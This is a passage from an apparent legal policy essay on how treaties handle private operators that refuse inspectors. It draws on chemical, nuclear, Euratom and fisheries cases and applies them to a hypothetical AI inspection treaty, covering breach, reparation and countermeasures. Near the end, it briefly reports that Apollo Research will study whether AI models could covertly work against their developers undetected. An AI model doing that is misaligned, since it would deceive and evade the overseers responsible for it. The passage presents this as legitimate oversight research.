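The OPCW had planned to inspect American industry in 1999. When these inspections proved impossible, it moved some of them to other countries. The Arms Control Association reports that governments there resented this because their chemical industries were getting more inspections than the American one. Their complaint was fair, since every inspection takes up a company's time and puts some of its secrets at risk. The extra inspections also did not make up for the missed ones, because an inspection in one country reveals nothing about an undeclared plant in another.

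Inspecting a substitute site would help an AI inspectorate even less. If only a handful of sites can train the most capable models, there may be no comparable site to inspect.

The American delay also reportedly led several countries to resist pressure to speed up their own ratifications of the convention. Leklem found that the United States' own failure severely limited its ability to use the convention's procedures against Iran, which it suspected of keeping a stockpile of chemical weapons. The United States had similar trouble getting India to clarify its declaration. An American official admitted that the delay weakened the country's ability to question others about compliance.

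Several people called US inaction under the Chemical Weapons Convention non-compliance. This non-compliance was so important because, as OPCW director-general José Bustani said in April 1998, "everybody expects the United States to set the example". Diplomats called it "technical non-compliance", and Bustani warned that tolerance of it was limited. Senator Joseph Biden went further that month, telling the Senate that inaction had made the country "a violator of the Convention".

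The OPCW itself was more careful. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, explains that it treated many such cases as "implementation deficiencies" to avoid creating political animosity. He gives the American delay as an example of the problems it had to manage. Trapp held senior posts at the organisation for 13 years, so he is well informed but not detached.

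The word "technical" has no legal basis in the convention, which does not rank breaches by severity or separate administrative failures from material ones, as Trapp points out. Under the ILC Articles, a state that does not send a complete declaration by the date it is due is in breach. Calling the breach "technical" signaled how strongly other governments should object, but it did not change what the United States owed them.

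The OPCW had practical reasons for caution. Many parties besides the United States were late with their declarations. Only 78 of the 108 parties had submitted them by the end of April 1998, nearly half of those late, and almost a third of first declarations were still missing at the end of 1999. The OPCW also needed American money. In the summer of 1997, while the United States and Japan were withholding funds, Bustani told the parties that he would soon have to halt inspections. The OPCW therefore had an obvious incentive to avoid a legal dispute with one of its main funders, although nobody has shown that this was why it held back.

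The convention allows the OPCW's Executive Council to ask a state to fix a problem by a set date, but when states lacked laws or declarations, the OPCW mostly offered advice and technical help. In 2003 its members agreed on a plan that gave everyone two years to pass the necessary legislation and set up working national authorities. Ten years later, 97 parties still had not taken all the measures they needed. Trapp defends the cooperative approach, arguing that it builds lasting capacity and commitment, but concedes that it takes a lot of time and resources.

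#### Rationing visits after the law had passed

Under the new rules, the Commerce Department planned to host far fewer industry inspections than the OPCW had asked for, citing a shortage of money and staff. It would host only one team at a time. It also would not support industry inspections within a week of each other, saying it needed to protect commercial information.

No company had refused access here, but a government that must escort every inspector can limit access by employing too few escorts. The effect on verification is much the same as if some plants had refused entry. On the strict view, refusing a visit that the convention entitles inspectors to make would be a breach whatever the department's budget. A shortage of staff is a poor excuse on the diligence view too, at least for a rich state that sets the budget itself. The problem would be worse under an AI treaty, because few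 people understand a large cluster of chips well enough to escort inspectors around it, and companies probably pay them better than governments do.

### No known case of a plant refusing

There appears to be no publicly documented case of a private chemical plant turning OPCW inspectors away. This is a little surprising given how many inspections there have been, but it is weaker evidence of cooperation than it looks.

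The OPCW keeps most of what it learns confidential. A government can require it to protect all the information in that government's declarations and inspections, and the organisation does not release inspectors' findings without the permission of the countries concerned. If a factory owner in Ohio refused entry in the morning but gave way that afternoon when officials arrived with a warrant, the inspection would still have taken place, the government would have kept its commitment, and nobody would have had much reason to publicise the refusal.

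Companies may rarely refuse, or governments may deal with refusals quietly. The first is probably the main explanation, because the American industry had backed the convention and expected the visits.

Refusals seem more likely in challenge inspections, which no government has yet requested. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, noted that the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention without asking for an inspection there. He thought the timing and target of any request would depend on political considerations, including protecting intelligence sources and avoiding a retaliatory request.

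Governments were just as hesitant over Syria. After new reports of chemical attacks in 2014, the OPCW sent a fact-finding mission with the Syrian government's agreement, although the convention had formal procedures for such cases. According to Trapp, states seem to have feared the political risks of using those procedures, and a failed attempt could have damaged the procedures themselves. States have therefore never tested the convention's strongest access rules against an unwilling facility owner.

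### Kalaye Electric

In February 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, visited Iran with a team of safeguards officials. They raised public reports that the Kalaye Electric Company's workshop in Tehran had been involved in enriching uranium. Iranian officials agreed that the workshop had made parts for centrifuges, which enrich uranium, but said that nobody had used nuclear material there. The IAEA asked to see the workshop and take environmental samples, which can reveal microscopic uranium particles long after the material is gone.

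The IAEA took about six months to get the samples, and its director-general reported on the dispute to the agency's board three times that year. The first report, *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2003), dated 6 June, records that Iran at first declined the request. Iran then let inspectors into part of the site in March and all of it in May, but still did not allow sampling. According to the IAEA's November report of the same title, Iranian officials kept one building closed during the March visit, saying that it was used for storage and that they had no keys.

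A team of centrifuge experts went to Iran in June and again left without samples. In The Irish Times' *Tehran denies refusing access to nuclear plant*, an Iranian spokesman says nobody hampered the inspectors, but a source familiar with the inspections confirms that Iran refused the sampling.

Iran again refused to allow sampling at Kalaye in July, then agreed in August. The IAEA's August report describes "considerable modification of the premises" since the inspectors' first visit, which could make the samples less reliable. Iran said that it was converting a storage facility into a laboratory. The samples nonetheless contained particles of enriched uranium that did not match anything Iran had declared. In October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges at Kalaye with uranium gas. It had previously blamed leaking valves for the disappearance of 1.9 kilograms of that gas.

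An AI inspectorate could not count on finding evidence after a long delay. Uranium particles survive repainting, but a developer with six months to prepare could wipe its logs and replace its servers, which might leave inspectors with nothing to find.

#### The reasons Iran gave

Although the Kalaye site carried a company's name, private ownership is not among the several reasons the IAEA's accounts record Iran giving in the dispute. Iran mainly argued that it did not have to accept such visits and sampling because it had no Additional Protocol in force. In June the head of its atomic energy organisation told reporters that Kalaye was "a non-nuclear location" and that the request went against Iran's agreements with the agency, according to the Acronym Institute's *IAEA Increases Pressure On Iran Over Nuclear Inspections* (2003).

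A claim of private ownership would have been hard to believe anyway. Iran Watch, a website that tracks the country's weapons programmes, lists Kalaye as a state-owned company under the same atomic energy organisation and adds that it was reportedly registered as a watch factory. The agency reported that "the Iranian authorities" refused access to the closed building. That refusal was an act of the state under Article 4 of the ILC Articles, whoever owned the workshop. Kalaye is therefore a poor example of a firm defying its government, but it is a good example of how an inspectorate treats a company site. The IAEA made its requests to Iran and blamed Iran when they failed.

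Iran's argument about the Additional Protocol had some force. The IAEA agreed that Iran did not have to declare a workshop that made centrifuge parts, and it based its request on Iran's promise of transparency rather than on a clear legal right. But Iran had enriched small amounts of uranium at Kalaye, and the agency considered that enough to make the workshop a facility that Iran should have declared under its existing agreement. Iran's legal case for keeping inspectors out therefore depended on its account of what had happened inside, which the inspectors could not check without access.

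The same circular problem could easily arise with AI. A treaty might give inspectors a right to visit data centres above a certain amount of computing power, and a developer might say its building falls below the threshold. If the state accepts this and the inspectorate does not, the inspectors need access to find out whether they have a right to it. The IAEA's power to request a special inspection is one way to resolve such a dispute, but in the Kalaye reports the agency relies on repeated requests, meetings and pressure from its board.

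#### Whom the agency blamed

The board was tactful at first. In its statement of 19 June, it expressed concern at Iran's past failures to report nuclear material and said it expected Iran to grant all the access the agency thought necessary. It also noted ElBaradei's call for Iran to allow sampling at "the particular location" where people alleged that enrichment had taken place. Neither the statement nor the call named Kalaye, but the American ambassador did, and asked the board whether Iran had something to hide there.

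In September the board gave Iran until the end of October to remedy its failures and cooperate fully. Before the deadline, Iran promised to disclose all its nuclear activities and made its admission about Kalaye. It signed an Additional Protocol in December, and in January 2004 inspectors returned to the workshop under the protocol's access rules (IAEA 2004).

The November report listed Iran's failures to report the tests at Kalaye, to provide design information about the test facility, and, "on many occasions", to cooperate, through concealment. It said that Iran had breached its safeguards agreement. All of these findings concerned the state. The report did not treat the months of delay over sampling as a separate breach, perhaps because the agency's right to the samples had been uncertain when it asked for them.

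A finding by the agency's staff is not a formal decision by its board. In 2003 the board passed two resolutions on Iran but did not refer the case to the UN Security Council, although it did refer North Korea's that year, according to the IAEA's annual report. The board formally found Iran in non-compliance only in September 2005. That month, Iran's Permanent Mission to the IAEA sent the agency *Iranian Nuclear Policy and Activities* (2005), which rejected the word "concealment" and argued that Iran had to report a new facility only 180 days before putting nuclear material into it. Even if that argument holds for other sites, it does not apply to Kalaye, where Iran had by its own account used uranium years before it told the agency.

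### European nuclear inspectors and the operator

The OPCW and the IAEA have to work through governments. But the Euratom Treaty of 1957, which set up a common nuclear regime for a group of European states, lets the European Commission deal directly with companies. Operators of nuclear installations must give it declarations and records, and it employs its own inspectors.

Article 81 gives those inspectors access at all times to the places, data and people they need to check nuclear material. If anyone opposes an inspection, the Commission must apply to the president of the European Court of Justice for an order to enforce it, and the president has three days to decide. If waiting would be dangerous, the Commission can issue the order itself and ask for the court's approval afterwards. The national authorities must then make sure the inspectors get in.

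This arrangement divides responsibility more clearly than the chemical or nuclear conventions do. An operator that refuses access breaches its own duty under the treaty, so its refusal need not be treated as the state's act. The state has a separate duty to enforce the order, which it meets if its police secure access. Otherwise it has disobeyed a specific instruction, and a court would not need to ask what a reasonably diligent government might have done.

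Under a clause like Article 81, the developer of the closed data centre would be in the wrong from the first day, but the state only if it ignored an order to allow the inspection. Because records are easy to delete, the emergency power would matter more than the ordinary three-day procedure. There seems to be no reported case in which the court's president has had to order an inspection. As with the chemical plants, that could mean operators cooperate anyway, or that the existence of the power persuades them to.

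#### Advanced Nuclear Fuels

Article 83 allows the Commission to punish an operator that breaks the safeguards rules. The lightest penalty is a warning. Beyond that, it can withdraw financial or technical help, put the company under outside administration for up to four months, or take away some or all of its nuclear material. An appeal to the court suspends the penalty unless the court orders otherwise. This protects companies from mistaken penalties but could also help one that is trying to delay.

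In August 1990 the Commission used the third of these penalties against Advanced Nuclear Fuels, which made reactor fuel at Lingen in Germany, placing the company under administration for four months. The company had sent enriched uranium to the United States without the required notice, apparently because its staff thought the containers were empty. It challenged the decision, but the Court of Justice dismissed its case in January 1993.

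Advanced Nuclear Fuels had not refused entry to anyone, so the case does not directly show what happens when a company refuses access. It does show that an international body can impose a serious penalty on a private company for breaking a verification rule, and that a court can uphold the penalty. The Commission still needed the state, because the treaty requires it to agree with the government concerned on who will run the company, and it relies on governments to ensure that penalties are carried out.

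The Commission sometimes acts against the state instead of the operator. At Sellafield in England, high radiation and poor visibility had for years prevented its inspectors from properly checking an old storage pond. In March 2004 the Commission formally demanded that the British government produce a plan to fix this. The treaty allowed it to pursue either the company or the state, and it chose the state, which had the money to fix the problem. This was not a case of private refusal, because the operator was a state-owned company and the obstacle was physical.

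Few countries would find it easy to copy this system for AI. Euratom works because its members accepted a common court and gave an outside body direct power over companies on their territory. American critics objected that chemical inspections handed sovereignty to an international organisation, and that objection would apply much more strongly to a treaty that let a foreign official put an American AI developer under administration.

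### When a captain refuses boarding

Fisheries law must cover refusals that happen far from any police force. Under the UN Fish Stocks Agreement of 1995, which covers fish that migrate or straddle national boundaries, inspectors from one country can board another country's fishing vessels on the high seas in areas managed by a regional fisheries organisation. The vessel is usually privately owned, and the country where it is registered, called the flag state, is responsible for it.

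Under Article 22, if the captain refuses an inspection, the flag state must order the captain to accept it immediately. If the captain still refuses, the flag state must suspend the vessel's authorisation to fish and order it back to port. It must also tell the inspecting state what it has done. The only exception is when accepted rules on safety at sea require a delay.

These steps are an existing example of Oyarzábal's idea of a treaty that spells out what diligence requires. In 2015, in a case brought by a group of West African states, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that a flag state has a due diligence duty to prevent illegal fishing and is not automatically responsible for a vessel's violations. But a government can send an order and suspend a licence without the captain's cooperation, so a flag state that does neither has little basis for claiming it was diligent.

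The agreement also penalises refusal in a way that a company can't easily treat as a business expense, because a vessel without an authorisation can't lawfully fish.

#### The squid boats near the Galápagos

In August 2022 an American coast guard ship, the *James*, approached a large fleet of Chinese squid boats in the Pacific, near the Galápagos Islands. Three of the boats sailed away rather than accept inspection, and one turned towards the *James*, forcing it to take evasive action, the Associated Press reported that November. Although China had signed but never ratified the Fish Stocks Agreement, it belonged to the South Pacific's regional fisheries organisation, which had adopted the agreement's boarding procedures for its own waters. China therefore had a duty to deal with a refusal through its membership of that organisation.

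China sided with its fleet, and its foreign ministry accused the Americans of behaving unsafely and unprofessionally and called on them to stop. Accounts from the time do not mention China ordering the three captains to submit or suspending their authorisations.

If China gave no such order and had no safety reason for the delay, it did not do what Article 22 requires, whatever the captains' motives and whether or not anyone in Beijing had told them to flee. But no tribunal has examined the incident. Much of the public evidence comes from the United States, and a flag state can discipline a captain without announcing it. The regional organisation revised its boarding rules in 2023. A clearer rule may make future refusals harder to defend, but it does not settle who was at fault in this incident.

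The squid boat incident is the closest example in this record to a private operator turning inspectors away. It also shows the weakness of leaving the remedy to the operator's own government. Article 22 specifies what the flag state must do, but if the flag state chooses to defend its fleet instead, the inspectors cannot stop the boats from leaving. An AI developer whose government regards it as a national champion might expect similar protection.

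### How much weight the record can bear

Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, a court interpreting a treaty takes account of what the parties have done under it, if this establishes that they agree about its meaning. A state accused of failing to open a data centre could try to argue from the chemical weapons record that the parties did not regard a missing inspection law as a breach, because the OPCW tolerated the lack of one in the United States for years and preferred to speak of deficiencies.

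That argument should probably fail. Other governments complained, the OPCW's director-general spoke of non-compliance, and an American senator called his country a violator. None of them accepted that the delay in Congress excused the United States. Their disagreement about how strongly to object does not show that they thought nothing was wrong. The OPCW's politeness is better evidence of how international organisations behave than of what the convention means.

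The record also gives limited help in choosing between the strict view and the diligence view. The United States took 18 months to pass a law that it knew it needed, and Iran hid what it had done, so both would be responsible under either standard. Distinguishing the two views would require a case in which a government did everything reasonable and a company still kept the inspectors out. There is no clear public record of such a case. Most cases that become public are ones in which the government was the problem, since there is little to report when a government quickly overcomes a refusal.

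Inspectorates have good reasons to avoid formal findings. They have to come back next year, and they rely on the government they would be accusing for visas, escorts and often money. At the OPCW, compliance decisions also went through a council that worked by consensus for its first 15 years, which one observer quoted by Trapp called a "culture of deferral". When it became clear that the United States and Russia would miss the final deadline for destroying their chemical weapons, members spent more than a year negotiating a response. The decision they adopted in 2011 uses the word "compliance" only twice, both times in its preamble.

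Patience did produce results, as Congress passed its law and Iran eventually allowed the sampling. It is hard to know whether a formal accusation would have worked faster or made both governments more resistant. But delays of about three years in the American case and six months in the Iranian case would be far too long for inspectors who need to check a training run.

If the developer in the example kept its data centre shut, the inspectorate would most likely write to the government, call it an implementation problem, and offer to help draft an inspection law. That response would not show that the government was complying with the treaty. It would also be a pity if the refusal stayed confidential, as the chemical ones may have. Negotiators could require the inspectorate to tell every party about each refusal and how long it lasted, without assigning fault. This would be easier to agree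 on than a procedure for deciding whether a state was in breach, and the other parties would at least know which buildings inspectors had been unable to check.

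## What follows for a state found in breach

If a state is in breach, the consequences in the ILC Articles apply even if an inspectorate calls the lack of an inspection law a deficiency. Under Article 30, the state must end a continuing breach and, if circumstances require, give assurances that it will not happen again. Article 31 requires full reparation for any injury. Under Article 29, the state must still provide the access it promised, even if it pays compensation.

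The steps a state must take to end the breach depend on why it is in breach. Under the strict view, it has to get the inspectors in. Under the diligence view, it has to start making the effort it failed to make, usually by passing an inspection law and using it. If officials told the company to refuse, they must at least withdraw the instruction. In the closed data centre example, the strict and diligence views require much the same action, because the lack of an inspection law keeps the inspectors out.

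A statute is also the most convincing assurance that the breach will not recur. A minister's promise that the developer will cooperate next time adds little to the memorandum that has just failed to secure access.

### What reparation means for a missed inspection

The ILC Articles recognise three forms of reparation: restitution, compensation and satisfaction. Restitution means restoring the situation that existed before the breach, unless that is impossible or grossly disproportionate. Inspectors admitted three weeks late may find that the developer has deleted logs, which nobody can restore. The other parties could then reasonably ask for the nearest substitute, such as backup files, interviews with engineers, or a longer period of monitoring.

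Compensation covers damage that can be priced, which is easy for the inspectors' wasted flights but hard for the other parties' loss of confidence. A government that sped up its own AI programme because it no longer trusted the treaty would also struggle to recover the cost, since the ICJ requires a "sufficiently direct and certain" causal link between breach and injury. *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Compensation* (2026) explains that this link is a condition of reparation, not of responsibility itself. One open question in the International Law Commission's new project on compensation is whether a state that suffered no direct injury may claim compensation on behalf of one that did.

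Satisfaction may be an acknowledgement of the breach, an expression of regret or an apology. These can matter later, because a government that has publicly admitted it needed an inspection law will find it hard to argue otherwise if a firm refuses access again.

### When the company cannot pay

The Seabed Disputes Chamber of ITLOS also held in its 2011 opinion that a seabed miner and its sponsoring state are liable in parallel, each for its own failures. They are not jointly liable, so a claimant can't collect the whole sum from whichever has more money. If the miner pays for the actual damage in full, the state owes no reparation.

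The Chamber concluded that a state owes money only for damage caused by its own lack of diligence, and that the claimant must prove that causal link. It rejected some governments' argument that the state should cover whatever a miner could not pay. The Chamber recognised that its approach could leave some damage uncompensated and suggested that the International Seabed Authority consider a trust fund.

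Suppose an AI treaty copied these rules and the inspectorate had a contract with each developer. Suppose also that a developer refused an inspection, which cost the inspectorate $3 million, and paid $1 million before going bankrupt. A state that had a good inspection law and used it promptly would owe none of the remaining $2 million, but a state with no such law might owe it if the inspectorate could show that a law would have gotten its inspectors access.

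The Chamber took these rules from the wording of the seabed convention, so negotiators of an AI treaty could choose to make states cover the shortfall. In the closed data centre example, the developer has no obligation to the inspectorate, so the other parties can claim only against the state.

The Chamber also confirmed that a state can be responsible without any material damage, which matters more for inspections. Most refused inspections would cause little financial loss, so requiring damage would leave most access clauses without a remedy. Without proving damage, the other parties can still demand access, assurances and an acknowledgement of the breach.

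### Which states may complain

Article 42 of the ILC Articles lets an "injured" state invoke another state's responsibility. When a state owes a duty to a whole group, as it would under an AI treaty, another member counts as injured only if the breach specially affects it or radically changes every member's position regarding further performance of the duty. Chatham House, a London research institute, describes the states that qualify as a narrow group. A state that had requested a challenge inspection of the data centre might argue that the refusal specially affected it, particularly if it had limited its own training runs in return for the right to inspect.

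Writers disagree more about whether a refusal radically changes every other state's position. Singh (2014), in *Countermeasures and the Iranian Nuclear Issue*, argues that a breach meets this test only if it undermines every other state's future performance of the same duty. He thinks breaches of nuclear safeguards duties do not meet it, although other writers treat the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a bargain in which each state's performance depends on everyone else's.

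Singh's reading fits the text, but it seems less persuasive for an AI treaty in which every party has to open its data centres. A government could physically keep admitting inspectors after a rival had shut them out, but it might see no reason to if it had accepted the risk to its companies' secrets only because its rivals accepted the same risk.

Under Article 48, a treaty party that does not count as injured may still demand an end to the breach and assurances for the future if the duty protects a collective interest of the parties, as an AI access clause almost certainly would. That party may also claim reparation in the interest of the injured state or of those the duty benefits.

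A party that wants to keep its claim should object in writing, because Article 45 bars a claim if the injured state has accepted, by its conduct, that the claim has lapsed. A few months of silence would probably not count as acceptance, but years of describing a breach as a technical problem might let the other side argue that the claim has lapsed.

### The treaty's own compliance procedure

The parties will usually use any procedure the treaty provides before they rely on these general rules. At the OPCW, the Executive Council can set a state a deadline for correcting a problem by a two-thirds vote of all its members, as Trapp explains, so one friendly government cannot block the decision.

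If the state misses that deadline, Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the conference of all the parties suspend some of the state's rights under the convention until it complies. The conference may also recommend collective measures, but only where prohibited activities could seriously damage the convention's purpose. Refusing access is probably not such an activity, although it might conceal one. In particularly grave cases, the conference must bring the matter to the UN General Assembly and Security Council.

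Suspending a state's rights puts pressure on it only if the state values those rights. A state that hosts a leading AI company might not much mind losing its vote in the inspectorate. It would probably mind more losing access to advanced chips or shared safety research, so negotiators could make that access a benefit of membership.

The IAEA's procedure looks more automatic. Under Article XII.C of its statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the director-general, who passes the report to the agency's board. The board "shall" call on the state to remedy any non-compliance it finds and "shall" report the non-compliance to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state does not correct the problem within a reasonable time, the board may cut off assistance and ask for the return of nuclear material and equipment. The agency may also suspend the state's membership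 rights.

The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* points out that these steps are clear and automatic only in theory. The board has to find a state in non-compliance, and it rarely does. The Vienna-based research centre VCDNP (2022) counted six cases in the agency's history.

Referring a breach to the Security Council can take a long time. In June 2025 the IAEA board found Iran in non-compliance over undeclared nuclear material and activities. The draft resolution, quoted in PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog censures Iran*, cited failures to cooperate since 2019. The board reported the finding to the Security Council fifteen months later, in September 2026, according to Murphy (2026) in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The vote was 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions. Russia and China, which can both veto action by the Council,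 voted against.

By then Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's enrichment plants, and Iran was refusing to let inspectors back into them. The war makes this an extreme case, and the Iranian government, not a private owner, was keeping the inspectors out. But a host state that has a veto, or whose close ally has one, could expect similar protection under an AI treaty that relied on the Security Council.

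The Council can still be powerful when a veto cannot block it. In 2025 it reimposed six binding resolutions on Iran, as the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2025) records. The 2015 nuclear deal had created a procedure under which the old restrictions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Russia and China disputed the result but could not veto it. An AI treaty could similarly make a penalty start automatically after a refusal unless the parties vote to stop it.

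### What other states may do in response

If the breach continues, an injured state may consider countermeasures, which are acts that would normally break an obligation but that international law excuses because they respond to another state's breach. Articles 49 to 54 limit their use. The International Law Commission's *Countermeasures*, part of its commentary on the articles, explains that their purpose is to induce the breaching state to comply, not to punish it. They should be reversible where possible and must end once that state has met its obligations.

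Before taking countermeasures, the injured state must demand compliance, announce its decision to take them and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent countermeasures to protect its rights before it gives that notice. It may not use force, so bombing the data centre would not be a lawful countermeasure. It also may not violate fundamental human rights or the protection of diplomats.

A countermeasure must also be proportionate to the injury, taking into account how serious the breach is and which rights are at stake. A 1978 arbitration arose after France stopped an American airline from changing to a different-sized aircraft in London on flights from the US west coast, and the United States responded by suspending Air France's flights to Los Angeles. The tribunal considered the principle at stake as well as the airlines' losses, and did not find the suspension clearly disproportionate.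 In the Danube dams case, by contrast, the ICJ held that Czechoslovakia's response to Hungary's breach was disproportionate because diverting the river deprived Hungary of its fair share of the water.

A refused inspection would involve little money but an important principle. Suspending an agreement to share AI research with the host state might be proportionate, particularly if the data centre could train a prohibited model. Cancelling every trade agreement with the host over one refused inspection would probably be disproportionate.

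The most obvious response by another state, shutting inspectors out of its own data centres, is legally risky. A countermeasure excuses a state's non-compliance only towards the state in breach. Under a treaty with 50 parties, a government that closed its data centres to inspectors would also breach its obligations to the 48 parties that had done nothing wrong.

Countermeasures must target the host state, but they may hurt its companies indirectly. That could be useful here, since the developer is the one refusing access. But a company may have its own treaty rights. In 2008 a tribunal held that Mexico could not use a dispute with the United States to justify a tax that violated an American company's rights under the North American Free Trade Agreement. A developer with similar protection under an investment treaty could bring a claim against the state taking the countermeasures.

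A state that takes countermeasures also bears the risk of being wrong about the breach. For example, it might treat any failed inspection as a breach and suspend an agreement with the host. If a tribunal later applies the diligence view and finds that the host did everything reasonable, the suspension is itself a breach.

Article 54 also leaves open whether states that are not injured may take countermeasures. In 2001 the Commission described state practice as "limited and rather embryonic". It listed cases such as the 1998 European ban on Yugoslav flights in response to the Kosovo crisis. Britain imposed that ban without the 12 months' notice its aviation agreement with Yugoslavia required.

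Governments can avoid most of these difficulties by choosing retorsion, a response that breaks no obligation. For example, a country with no treaty duty to sell advanced chips to the host state can stop selling them immediately, without proving a breach.

A treaty can also restrict countermeasures, as the World Trade Organization's rules do by requiring members to get authorisation first. Under Article 55, such special rules displace the general ones only if the two conflict or the parties meant to exclude the general ones. A compliance procedure alone is not enough. *Countermeasures to Ensure Compliance with Nuclear Non-Proliferation Obligations* argues that countermeasures remain available alongside the IAEA's procedure. An AI treaty should specify clearly whether countermeasures remain available alongside its own procedure.

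### When a refusal lets other parties suspend the treaty

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention provides a more drastic option, suspending or terminating the treaty, when a breach is "material". A breach is material if the state repudiates the treaty without justification or violates a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. If a treaty's limits mean little without inspections, there is a strong case that its access clause is essential.

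Not every failed visit should count as a material breach. Singh argues that, for nuclear safeguards, a breach should be material only if it is significant and the duty breached is closely tied to the treaty's main prohibitions. By that standard, a lasting refusal at one of the few sites able to train a prohibited model would probably be material, and an eight-hour delay would not.

After a material breach, Article 60 allows the other parties, by unanimous agreement, to suspend or end the treaty, either between themselves and the state in breach or among all parties. A specially affected party can suspend it between itself and that state. Any other party can suspend it for itself if the breach radically changes every party's position, a test similar to the one in Article 42. Suspension changes what the parties owe each other, whereas a countermeasure leaves the obligation in place and excuses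 a temporary failure to perform it.

Suspending the whole treaty with the host state is a poor way to gain access to a data centre, because it releases that state from the limits on AI training that the inspectors were meant to check. The other parties would do better to suspend only the benefits that the host state receives.

### The first weeks at the closed data centre

On the first day, another party can send the host state a written demand to admit the inspectors and preserve the developer's records. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a state up to ten days to answer a request for clarification. If Anyone Builds It's *Article XI Dispute Resolution*, part of a draft AI treaty, allows five because digital developments spread quickly. The developer might still be able to delete its logs in an afternoon, well before either deadline.

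The host state's most useful early step may be a short emergency law that forbids the developer to destroy records. Parliament could probably pass this faster than a full inspection statute, with its rules on warrants and trade secrets. Meanwhile, other governments could stop chip sales, and the inspectorate could tell every treaty party about the refusal.

An international court might issue a provisional order within weeks if the treaty gave it jurisdiction. The Seabed Disputes Chamber took about six weeks to issue one in NORI's case in 2026. A similar order could require the host state to protect the evidence, though the state would still need the power to make the developer obey.

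Most other remedies would arrive too late to influence a training run already under way. A final judgment on breach or compensation could take years. Suspension under Article 60 normally requires three months' notice, except in cases of special urgency. The IAEA's board generally meets five times a year, according to NTI's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Board of Governors* (2024), and an AI inspectorate's board would need to meet much more often to act in time.

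The host state ends its breach if it passes its inspection statute in the third month and police then bring the inspectors in. But if the developer wiped its servers in the first week, the other treaty parties still won't know what it trained. An AI treaty could reduce this risk by requiring states to make developers keep training records from the start, with copies stored out of their reach.

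## What AI commitments would require when a firm refuses

Reparation and countermeasures apply only when a state has promised something, and as of December 2026 states have promised very little about access to AI firms. Companies have made most of the existing commitments, often to their own government or to the public. Among the main arrangements, only the European Union's AI Act can legally compel a developer to open its models to outsiders.

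### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers of control. A company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and so does an outside auditor or evaluator. A committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

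The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump told reporters it was morally binding. It isn't a treaty either, because the Vienna Convention defines treaties as agreements between states and the other signatories are companies. If one of the six companies kept its auditor out of a data centre, no foreign government would have a claim against the United States.

Each company also chooses who examines it. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method.

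CNA (2026) reports that officials met company representatives on 3 December to set dates. The companies agreed to form internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for monitoring their models by 31 December. They committed to having minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and by that date they also "will aim to have" a board committee meet to review compliance.

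A promise to hire an auditor by a fixed date is stronger than one worded "will aim to have", because it requires a result, which anyone can check on 1 January, rather than an attempt. But none of the published dates applies to what the auditor may see, so a company could meet its deadline by hiring an auditor and showing it only a slide presentation.

If the United States joined an inspection treaty, it could cite the accord as evidence that it was paying attention to its AI companies, but little more. The accord gives American officials no power to admit anyone to a building, and the auditors work for the companies. The Seabed Disputes Chamber held that even an enforceable contract could not replace domestic law under the seabed convention, and this accord is weaker than a contract. The accord acknowledges that Congress or regulators might eventually codify the measures, but a law requiring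 private auditors would still not let international inspectors in unless it also provided for their access.

The government also has older agreements with individual developers. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda with the US AI Safety Institute that gave it access to major models before and after release. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes them as not legally binding. In 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI accepted similar testing by the institute's successor, CAISI, which had by then carried out about 40 evaluations, according to *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech* in the Romanian newspaper Jurnalul.

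These memoranda are the closest real counterpart to the one in the closed data centre example. Forty evaluations suggest that voluntary access works well most of the time. But CAISI belongs to the developers' own government, which buys their products and controls their exports. An international inspectorate would have no such leverage, so developers might find it much easier to refuse.

### OpenAI's outside assessors

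On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four research organisations that will examine its models from inside the company. The agreements give them much less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to outside evaluators in September.

The thezvi newsletter quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A six-person team from Apollo Research has four months to study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, with a follow-up planned for early 2027. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

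OpenAI keeps considerable control over these assessments. It can withhold information from Apollo because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection", and it selects the employees whom Apollo may interview, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Transluce has access only to the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment is narrower than METR had proposed. A former employee, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching auditors negotiate for small improvements in access that Altman had supposedly already promised.

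The terms on publication are better. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material from its reports, but it may not ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. If an employee tells Apollo something that Apollo cannot establish independently, Apollo needs OpenAI to attest to it before publishing. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so. An inspection treaty could usefully adopt that last rule, because it makes a refusal visible without anyone having to decide whether the refusal was justified.

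This access looks contractual. If OpenAI broke an agreement, the assessor might have a claim in an American court, depending on the terms, but no state would have broken a treaty.

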